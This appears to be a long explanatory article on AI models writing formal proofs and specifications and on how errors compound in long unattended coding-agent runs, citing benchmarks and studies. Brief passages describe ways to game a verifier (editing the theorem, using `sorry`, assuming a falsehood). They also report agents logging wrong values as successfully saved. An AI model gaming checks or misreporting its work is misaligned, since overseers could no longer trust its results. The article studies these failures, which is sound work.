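A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. Leroy describes proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it meets a specification. The recipient needs to trust only the checker, because it rejects a bad proof even if the supplier is careless, dishonest or a language model.

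Current tools differ in how much of the proof the model has to write. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, leave most of the proof to an automatic solver, and the model adds hints where the solver fails. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, the model writes the whole proof and a small program called the kernel checks it.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly takes the last digit off `cur` and puts it on the end of `res`:

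```
cur = 123    res = 0
cur = 12     res = 3
cur = 1      res = 32
cur = 0      res = 321
```

The hard part of the proof is finding a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every turn of the loop. Here the invariant is roughly that reversing the digits left in `cur` and appending them to `res` gives the final answer. This holds on the first line, and each turn preserves it. On the last line nothing is left in `cur`, so `res` must be the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and wrote the full proof of about 150 lines in around two minutes. The proof also covers negative numbers and results too large to store.

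The checker has to stop the model from changing the problem it was given. In this system, an agent may fill in only the proof and must leave the theorem byte-for-byte identical. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) screened for similar tricks, such as making the verifier assume something false, from which anything follows, or replacing the required result with `true`.

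### How quickly the results changed

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean generating code from a formal specification along with a proof that the code meets it, in contrast to vibe coding. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications. Its best-known results, 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, so no single model did that well. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), published earlier the same year, tested models on 189 tasks in Lean. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) followed with 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, and Serbanuta and colleagues attempted a version with 1,007 problems.

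| Study | Tasks | Model | Had to write | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, May 2025 | 189, Lean | o3 | Proof | 4.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | 2,334, Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | Code and proof | 67.5% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | 2,166, Verus | GPT-5 | Code and proof | 30.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | 2,361, Lean | GPT-5 | Code and proof | 17.9% |
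| Xie and colleagues, May 2026 | 1,006, Verus | GPT-5.5 | Proof | 13.8% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,007, Lean | Claude Opus 5.5 | Proof | 100% |

Part of the jump in the last row comes from the test setup. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, while Opus 5.5 could submit up to 40 times and see Lean's error messages between attempts. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 48.5% when it had ten rounds to repair its proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It may have seen some of those proofs in training, since they were public, but nobody had previously published Lean proofs for these problems.

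The 1,007 problems produced 1,325 theorems because some specifications needed several. Proving them all took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. A second run tried a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, first on every theorem and again proved them all, at a recorded cost of $643. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all of a ten-theorem sample at medium effort or above, while its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none at any setting. Cost is no longer a strong objection to proving small programs that already have a specification.

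But these programs are very small. The median solution in Xie and colleagues' benchmark has 33 lines. The models also received specifications that experts had reviewed and code that already worked. Serbanuta and colleagues, who verify blockchain software for customers, say they don't yet know how well the result holds for specifications written from scratch.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

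To see why the specification matters so much, suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers and asks for the output to be in order. In Dafny, the line beginning with `ensures` is a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the result:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no number in the output `b` be larger than a number after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order, so the postcondition holds and the proof is valid. Rechecking the proof with a better checker, or with more checkers, would give the same result.

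The specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and this is surprisingly easy to get wrong. If we require only that the output have the same length, the program can return `[0, 0, 0]` for `[3, 1, 2]`. If we also require that every number in either list appear somewhere in the other, it can return `[1, 2, 2]` for `[1, 1, 2]`. The condition we need is that each number appear equally often in both:

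```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With both postconditions, each input has only one possible output, so a program that passes verification is correct for every list. Without the second, a program can be proved to meet the specification and still return the wrong output. A proof removes the risk that the program departs from its specification, so any remaining risk of wrong output comes from the specification.

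Even the corrected version specifies only the result, not the running time, so a program could satisfy it and still take a week to sort a million numbers. If the list held customers sorted by surname, the specification would also have to define the order of two customers named Smith.

Weak specifications turn up in real benchmarks too. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. In these cases, the models had solved valid problems other than the intended ones.

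*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reports a more extreme case, found by reproducing a published method that writes a program in Dafny and then converts it to Python. When the method was run with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. For these programs, the verifier had checked basic properties such as termination, and nothing general about whether the answers were right. The cause was the example in the method's prompt, which also had no postcondition.

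### From English to a formal specification

If people keep giving instructions in English, a model can also write the formal specification. The translation from English then needs its own check, which a proof assistant can't provide because the English has no exact meaning.

Xie and colleagues say a specification should be sound, meaning that every correct program satisfies it, and complete, meaning that every program that satisfies it is correct. The sorting specification without the second postcondition is sound but not complete. A specification that required strictly increasing output would be unsound, since no program could satisfy it for a list with a repeated number.

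The researchers test a postcondition by turning it into a small program that takes an input and a proposed output and accepts or rejects the pair. This checker should accept the outputs of a program known to be correct and reject wrong outputs, which the researchers produce mostly by planting mistakes in correct programs. Each problem has an average of about 246 correct pairs and 2,255 wrong ones.

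This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in benchmark specifications that an agent had drafted under human review. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list and returns −1 for both if the value is absent. The specification also accepted positions −9 and −8. People can easily miss such errors because they read specifications with sensible answers in mind.

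With this kind of check, models were much worse at writing specifications than code. The table shows how often they succeeded on the first attempt when given an English description. A problem counts as a success in the last column only if the model produced a correct specification, correct code and an accepted proof for it.

| Model | Specification | Code | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% | 6.8% |
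| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2% | 95.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6% | 94.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.1% | 92.1% | 1.3% |

These scores date from May, and newer models may well do better. The run that proved all 1,325 theorems doesn't show whether they do, because it started from the benchmark's own specifications. But even if every proof now succeeded, a model that wrote the right specification 57% of the time could produce a correct, proved program at most 57% of the time.

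Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, in which Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the code and the proof. The system accepts a program only if the proof refers to the written specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the accepted programs still failed hidden tests. The most likely reason is a weak or mistaken specification, though a fault in the tools or the tests could also be the cause.

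The tests that Xie and colleagues use need a correct program to generate the right answers, and someone who asks an agent for new software doesn't have one. The closest substitute is probably to show the requester a few odd results that the specification allows, such as an empty list as the sorted version of `[3, 1, 2]`, and ask whether they are acceptable. Most people can answer that without reading Dafny, but this check only works if someone is available to answer.

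Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced Project Code Confidence, or C2, on November 30, 2026, according to *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026). C2 combines language models with tools such as Lean. It reads a project's existing code and documentation to work out what the program should do, then tries to prove that the program does it in every case. If the proof fails, C2 writes an ordinary test to confirm that the bug is real, rates its severity and suggests a fix.

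AWS tried C2 on 22 open-source projects and found nine flaws in a widely used Rust library, as well as a bug in a database used by payment systems that could have charged customers twice. The confirming test is useful because a developer can run it without trusting the inferred specification. When C2 finds nothing, though, the result is only as good as the specification it inferred. If the code and the documentation both define an inactive account by its last login, C2 could prove Program A correct. The tool is in early access, and AWS's announcement gave no figures for how many bugs it misses.

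### How much software can be specified

Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which compilers verify programs as a built-in last step and people write only specifications. They expected AI to cut the labor that had kept formal verification rare. They drew a close analogy with automated theorem proving, where AI had quickly improved at writing formal mathematical proofs. The labor of proving small programs correct has since fallen faster than their results suggested.

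Yang and colleagues argued the opposite in 2011, saying that many compiler bugs were beyond even future verification tools because the specifications to check against were "never written down in a precise way". Compilers are better defined than most software. If the rules for a safe optimization are often unwritten, the rules for a good customer-service page are even less likely to be written down precisely. Haldar similarly argues that most business software has no fixed notion of correctness.

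The sceptics seem right about whole programs, but missing definitions can sometimes be written. CompCert's developers wrote the ones they needed, and the first version took them about five years. That effort is worthwhile for a compiler, a sorting routine or a reader for a published file format, because the definition changes slowly and many people rely on it. A model can now do much of the proving for such components unattended. A shop that changes its discount rules every month benefits much less from a complete specification, because it would have to rewrite it just as often.

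Unattended coding doesn't always need a complete specification, however. The program that deletes inactive accounts could come with a single proved rule:

```
for every account a:
  a.on_legal_hold  ⇒  a still exists after the program runs
```

A program that deletes nothing satisfies this rule, just as the empty list satisfied the sorting specification. Proving the rule therefore doesn't show that the program does its job, but it excludes one of the worst things the program could do, and the company's lawyers can state the rule without deciding what "inactive" means. A few such rules would make an overnight run considerably safer, though they would still depend on the data. If a lawyer's email about a new lawsuit never reached the database, the program could erase the account and the proof would still be valid.

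## How one mistake leads to others

Most programs have not been proved correct, so in an unattended run some wrong choices pass the checks, and the next task starts from code that contains them. People often call what follows "compounding errors", a phrase that covers three different processes.

Suppose an agent extends the account software overnight, one task per turn, and gets a detail wrong in every tenth task. If the mistakes are unrelated, they simply accumulate, so a hundred tasks leave ten mistakes.

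An error propagates when a later step inherits it from an earlier one. For example, if an early task wrongly defines an inactive account by its last login, the reminder emails, monthly report and storage cleanup may all use that definition and come out wrong. Correcting that one mistake fixes all three features.

In an error spiral, existing errors raise the rate at which new ones appear, so errors accumulate faster than anyone repairs them. For example, an agent that receives a complaint about the reminder emails might add an exception to the email code and leave the definition of "inactive" unchanged. The software then has two rules about who is inactive, and whoever makes the next change has to know about both.

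### The arithmetic of long runs

The usual argument that long runs must fail is about accumulation. If each step succeeds with probability p, then all n steps succeed with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. If a check catches 90% of the errors and the agent repairs those, only one step in a thousand leaves an error behind, and the figure rises to about 90%:

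```
0.99^100   ≈ 0.37
0.999^100  ≈ 0.90
```

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest run, H, that an agent completes with a given probability s:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

When s is one half, an agent that is right 99% of the time can run for about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can run for about 693. The formula makes long runs look hopeless, but it also implies that a small gain in accuracy, barely visible on a short test, can make runs ten times longer.

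Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, with the same chance of error throughout, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Neither assumption is very accurate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs, nearly all of them with every step labeled right or wrong. When agents were fixing problems in software projects, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For general tasks that agents carried out by typing commands in a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

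Errors come in clusters. For a given total number of errors, clustering leaves more runs with no errors and the remaining runs with more errors on average. Some of the clustering probably reflects difficulty, since a hard task would produce several wrong steps in a row even if none of them caused the next. But when language models judged whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one, the share judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

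The assumption that agents never recover from mistakes is also wrong. In the software projects, agents that had made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,794 runs on terminal tasks and found that 71% of the successful ones had recovered from at least one error. Because a run can succeed despite errors, p^n is the wrong quantity for most programming work. It fits best when every step matters and the agent gets no sign that a step has failed.

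The 90% figure for the check is an average over different kinds of error, so applying it to any one kind assumes that the check catches them all equally well. A type checker may catch nearly every misplaced number but never a misunderstanding about what "inactive" means.

### The threshold for a spiral

A simple recurrence shows how errors that lead to other errors interact with repair. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data:

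```
D(t+1) = D(t) × (1 + a − r) + b
```

D(t) is the number of defects in the code after turn t. Each turn adds b fresh defects, each existing defect induces a new ones on average, and the agent repairs a share r of the existing ones. Suppose that b is 2 and a is 0.05, so that twenty existing defects lead to one more every turn. Starting from none, the number of defects depends heavily on the repair rate:

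| Turn | r = 0.15 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 22 |
| 50 | 20 | 100 | 169 |
| 100 | 20 | 200 | 624 |

The threshold is at r = a. When the agent repairs defects faster than they induce new ones, the total settles at b/(r − a), which here is 2/0.10, or 20. When the two rates are equal, the total grows linearly because only the fresh defects add to it. When repair is slower, the existing defects multiply. In the last column they multiply by only 1.02 each turn, but the total still passes 600 by turn 100.

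The number of fresh defects, b, doesn't affect which side of the threshold a project is on. A model that made half as many fresh mistakes would cut the healthy project's defects from 20 to 10 and the spiraling project's from 624 to 312, but the 312 would still be growing. The difference is also hard to see early on. After ten turns the healthy project has 13 defects and the spiraling one has 22, and somebody who checked both then might not notice anything wrong.

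In a real project, these rates won't stay constant. Suppose, for example, that the agent can repair at most four defects per turn. The project in the first column still settles at 20 defects, where three repairs per turn keep the count steady. But above 40 defects, new ones appear faster than the agent can repair them. A single bad merge that added 25 defects would bring this stable project to 45, and the count would then keep rising.

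Codebases get measurably worse as agents keep extending them, but this alone doesn't show which side of the threshold a project is on, because code also gets worse when errors simply accumulate. Experiments on smaller tasks give some idea of a and r separately.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

The clearest evidence that errors can cause new errors comes from experiments that Sinha and colleagues published in September 2025. They made every step of the task easy so that failures on long runs could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, it gets a word and has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

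Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they didn't write out their reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

The researchers also scored each update separately. Suppose the correct total is 57, the model has reported 60, and the next number is −12. A report of 48 counts as correct because the model added properly to the total it had, even though the true total is now 45. This scoring counts only new slips, not errors carried over from earlier updates, and the rate of new slips rose as the run went on.

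Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To test each cause separately, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of those would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length did some harm. This drop was smaller in larger models and nearly absent in the largest, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

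Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, and more wrong answers lowered it more. Larger models did no better here. Sinha and colleagues call this effect "self-conditioning". They attribute it to training, in which models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong totals is another wrong total.

When the Qwen3 models could write out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get results rather than to continue a text, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

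Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 until the extra text filled its context. The reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, which supports the practice of starting a fresh agent for each task. But a model needs only the last total to keep a running total, whereas a coding agent may need a decision from thirty tasks ago.

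The evidence from programming is less encouraging for reasoning models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong solutions into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the model's own earlier answer or as the user's suggestion, without pointing out the mistakes. Performance fell by about 40% on coding problems and 38% on spatial mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so reasoning doesn't seem to give complete protection. A plausible but wrong program is harder to ignore than an old total because it looks like a sensible place to start.

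The coding test was hard, with 50 problems that the model had already failed once. Increasing the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered smaller models' performance by at least another 14%. Training these models on conversations with deliberately planted errors helped considerably, so the weakness may come partly from their training.

An inherited error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, process a long series of records and number each one. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of its answers so that the count was ten too high. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the count was still exactly ten too high in all 20 runs, because the model kept correctly adding one to a wrong number. When a reminder of the true count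 came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The reminder came from a program that already had the correct count, and a coding agent usually has no such program.

### What survives when the conversation ends

Starting a fresh agent removes the old conversation, but the error can survive in several other places.

When a conversation gets too long, or one agent hands over to another, a program selects what to keep in the notes or summary. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving out mistakes. They stopped agents partway through a task, such as filling in a weekly plan, just after the agents had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from 319 such points, and the researchers measured how many of the next few items were correct.

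The figure was 50% when the history was left unedited. It was 66% with a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% for a note of the same length that contained no information. The researchers also rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value from the start, but left the wrong value in the plan. The figure then fell to 44%, lower than when the mistake was left visible in the history.

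The researchers changed single entries instead of testing a real summarizing program, which wouldn't normally know the correct value. But agents also record wrong values as successfully saved without any tampering. In an earlier set of runs, agents declared 1,074 finished, and 393 of those ended with a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully saved. This suggests that a development loop's progress log should contain "inactive means no login for a year; nobody has confirmed this" rather than "inactive accounts: done".

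**Code that other code calls.** Suppose the first task of the night leaves this function in the repository:

```python
def is_inactive(account):
    return account.last_login < one_year_ago
```

Later tasks call it, as they should, and inherit its mistake. So far this is propagation, and one correction would fix everything. Then a paying customer who uses the service every day through a backup program complains about a reminder email, and an agent changes the email code:

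```python
if is_inactive(account) and not account.is_paying:
    send_reminder(account)
```

The complaint is resolved, but the function is still wrong. If somebody corrects the function a week later, the workaround becomes a new bug, because paying customers who really have stopped using the service will never get a reminder. In the recurrence, *a* stands for one error inducing another in this way.

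**Tests that match the bug.** An agent that writes tests after the code may take the expected answers from what the code already does:

```python
def test_old_login_is_inactive():
    account = Account(last_login=fourteen_months_ago,
                      last_api_call=yesterday)
    assert is_inactive(account)
```

This test makes the mistake a requirement, so it will fail if an agent corrects the function. In a loop that commits only passing code, the agent's quickest way to finish is then to put the mistake back. The test lowers r, so it could move a project across the threshold even though it adds no defect to the program.

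**Agents working in parallel.** Agents that start from the same commit inherit the same function. Some will call it, and others may copy the comparison with `last_login` into their own files. Columbia's DAPLab found that duplicated code is a common failure of coding tools. If there are five copies and only one is corrected, a later agent that searches the code for the usual rule will find the wrong one in the other four places.

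### How often agents recover

Three studies counted how many errors agents corrected without outside help. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) examined Qwen3-8B on tasks that involve calling software tools over several turns. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from agents using websites and desktop programs. *LH-Bench* (2026) covers 590 errors by agents turning interface designs into code.

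| Study | Work | Model | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Cai | Calling tools | Qwen3-8B | 18.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | Websites | GPT-5 | 32.8% |
| Duan and colleagues | Desktop programs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6% |
| Duan and colleagues | Desktop programs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% |
| *LH-Bench* | Designs into code | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% |

The studies define errors differently, so only the two desktop rows are directly comparable. Those rows suggest that newer models recover more often. Recoveries in Duan and colleagues' data usually took two or three steps.

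In the same data, however, agents did no better when they corrected only some errors than when they corrected none. They completed 18.0% of tasks in the first case and 20.6% in the second, compared with 60.0% when they corrected every error. Easy tasks probably account for part of the 60.0%.

In Li and Cai's experiments, the starting model repaired every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards finished tasks, led to fewer errors (a lower b in the recurrence) but left recovery rates (r) almost unchanged. Li and Cai's own method resumes failed runs with hints about what went wrong and trains the model on the results. It improved step recovery by 2.5 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and measured recovery only in the larger, so frontier models may respond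 quite differently.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested how well agents recover when they inherit a faulty state and nobody mentions the fault, which is the situation closest to the next turn of a development loop. Six agents did office-style work across several applications, each taking over from its own failed runs at various points after the original mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered completely in at most 7.7% of cases. Kimi K3 solved 66.9% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when it started from a clean state, but recognized only 8% to 19% of the errors it inherited.

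Runs in which the agent noticed an error passed only slightly more often than the others (15.6% versus 12.2%), because agents often identified a problem but left its consequences in place. All of these cases came from runs the agent had already failed once, so the figures understate how well agents recover from errors in general. They still give reason not to rely on a fresh agent to fix errors left by the previous one.

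### What decides whether a run converges

There is also a good argument that longer runs can reduce errors, because every turn of a loop is another chance to find and repair them. If the feedback is good, a longer run should end up closer to a correct program. The software company StrongDM claims that long runs now compound correctness rather than error. The recurrence allows for this, since the defect count in a project that starts with 100 defects and has a repair rate of 0.15 falls toward 20.

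The best evidence for the argument is a contrast that Rahman and colleagues found between two kinds of work. In software projects, the agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of the tasks. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, because in a software project a failing test exposes the error and a passing test confirms the repair. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. A task counted as solved if the final program passed the benchmark's tests, even if the program contained mistakes those tests don't cover.

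*LH-Bench* supports the same explanation with different errors in the same kind of work. Agents recovered from more than 85% of errors when they got a compiler-style message, which typically identifies the faulty line, but from only 17% when the error appeared as an ambiguous configuration problem. By contrast, asking a model to reconsider its work gives it no new information. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists the finding that such unaided self-correction is unreliable among the field's important negative results.

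Feedback also has to arrive while the agent can still recover. In the failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, half of the agents had made the decisive mistake by step 7, were past the point of recovery by about step 12, and saw the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's directory at step 2. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent proceeded as if it had worked. It built a website in the wrong place and discovered the mistake at step 23, when its attempt to commit the files to Git failed. Checking the current directory at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

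The agent then has to act on what it sees. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs with signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Agents that respond can still fail by misdiagnosing the problem. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after recovery had become impossible. The models in this study date from 2025, and current ones may well diagnose problems better. Corrections from outside can also fail because agents ignore them. In *Wink* (2026), a study of automatic course correction for coding agents, 37% of the agents that didn't recover had disregarded the instructions they were given.

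A single run can fix one kind of error while another kind spreads. Compiler errors disappear quickly because each produces a precise message within seconds. A wrong definition of a term such as "inactive" produces no message, so it is almost never repaired, however long the run continues.

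## What happens to code that agents keep extending

Most coding benchmarks can't show whether a project is in an error spiral, because they grade the agent on a single task in code that people wrote and then discard the result. In a few recent experiments, the agent instead has to keep adding features to its own code, which is much closer to how an unattended development loop works.

### Programs that grow in stages

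*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text or a pattern. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through its first version has to rework them at the second and fifth stages, which add languages.

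The instructions specify only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal structure itself and must build on it in later stages. Each stage begins with a new conversation, so the agent can learn about its earlier decisions only from the code. All the tests are held out, so the agent can't see them while it works.

The researchers report three solve rates. The core rate is the share of stages where the program passes the tests for behavior that the instructions state or show. The isolated rate also requires it to pass the stage's other tests, which cover error handling and less obvious cases. The strict rate also requires it to pass every test from the earlier stages. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from the paper. The rest come from the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the work.

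| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.5% | 27.6% | 13.3% |

The drop from core to isolated comes mostly from requirements the instructions leave for the agent to work out. The agents usually build what the text describes but miss some unusual case, so a good part of this drop may be due to specification gaps. The drop from isolated to strict comes from failures in earlier stages. If a program fails one test at the second stage and nobody fixes the fault, every later stage also fails the strict count, even if the agent writes every later feature correctly. The strict rate therefore doesn't show whether an agent keeps making mistakes or made only one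 early on.

None of the 15 models in the paper solved every stage of any problem. Newer models have raised the strict rate surprisingly little. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of 196 stages (16.3%), three more than GPT-5.5, and that difference could easily be chance.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their measure of structural erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds roughly one more. They combine this with the function's length to give it a "mass":

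```
mass(f)   = complexity(f) × √lines(f)

erosion   = mass of functions with complexity above 10
            ------------------------------------------
                      mass of all functions

verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated
            -------------------------------------
                          all lines
```

Suppose a small search program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
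|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| `print_match` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `find_matches` | 15 | 25 | 15 × 5 = 75 |

Only `find_matches` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 75/100, or 0.75. If the researchers' rules flag 10 of the 50 lines as wasteful and 8 lines duplicate other code, with 3 lines in both groups, verbosity is 15/50, or 0.30. Erosion can change abruptly because of the cutoff. If an agent reduced the complexity of `find_matches` from 15 to 10, erosion would fall to zero.

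Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program that at first left the reading of its options to a standard library. By the eighth stage the program read seven options by hand, each in two spellings, with code roughly like this:

```python
if word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
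    role = word[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
# ... and the same again for six more options
```

The main function had grown from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity from 13 to 92. One short helper function could have handled all seven options. Instead, an agent changing how options work has to edit 14 branches and may miss one.

The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-written open-source Python repositories. The human figures hardly depended on a project's popularity. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human repositories, but about five times more slowly per step than in the agents' code.

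The factor of five is hard to interpret because the steps differ. An agent's step adds a set of features to a small program, whereas a human repository's step is the interval between two sampled commits, often in a large, mature project. The study has no human solutions to the same 36 problems. Verbosity is also not always a fault. The popular machine-learning library `transformers` scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models.

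Newer models write less redundant code. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting scores 0.16 for verbosity on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, below the human average, but its erosion score is still 0.56.

### Asking for cleaner code

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to write better code. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that warned against habits such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks:

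| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Clean code | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Clean code | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Clean code | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

The code was much cleaner from the start, but in most cases it then got worse at about the same rate as before. Only GPT-5.4's code was cleaner at the end than at the beginning. A prompt that made the agents plan before coding had a similar but weaker effect.

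The results in the strict column count against the idea that clean code prevents errors. GPT-5.5 more than halved its erosion but solved fewer stages. Across the benchmark, the correlation between erosion at one stage and the pass rate at the next was close to zero (−0.018). The number of lines had a somewhat stronger correlation with the next pass rate (−0.212). Both measures correlated more strongly with the cost of the next stage (0.167 for erosion and 0.502 for lines).

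*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern across 33 tasks on six matched pairs of cleaner and messier code. Agents were as likely to finish tasks in the messier code as in the cleaner code, but they reopened already-edited files about a third less often in the cleaner code.

Erosion therefore looks like better evidence of rising costs than of rising errors, at least over runs of eight stages or fewer. Finding out whether errors lead to more errors requires tracking the errors themselves.

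### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026), Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon cut the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes. A language model wrote a request for each change, based on the tests that the project's developers had added. The agent then received the requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and worked on the code it had left after the previous request. After every request, a grader ran the held-out tests for that request and all the earlier ones. The grader gave the agent no feedback, and the chain continued whether or not the tests passed.

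Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the ten models, with every test passing at the end of 66.7% of its chains. Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, at 39.2%, and the average was 51%. Cuadron and Gupta contrast these results with a success rate of about 95% on single requests that start from correct code. The contrast is weaker than it seems, because twenty independent requests, each with a 95% chance of success, would all succeed only about 36% of the time.

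The models completed between 27.5% and 55.8% of chains by a stricter count, which requires every request to succeed at its own step and nothing to break along the way. Cuadron and Gupta calculated that assuming a constant risk of a first failure at each request predicts this share to within three percentage points for every model. Accumulation therefore explains quite well how often chains stay free of errors, but not what happens after the first error, because this count covers only error-free chains.

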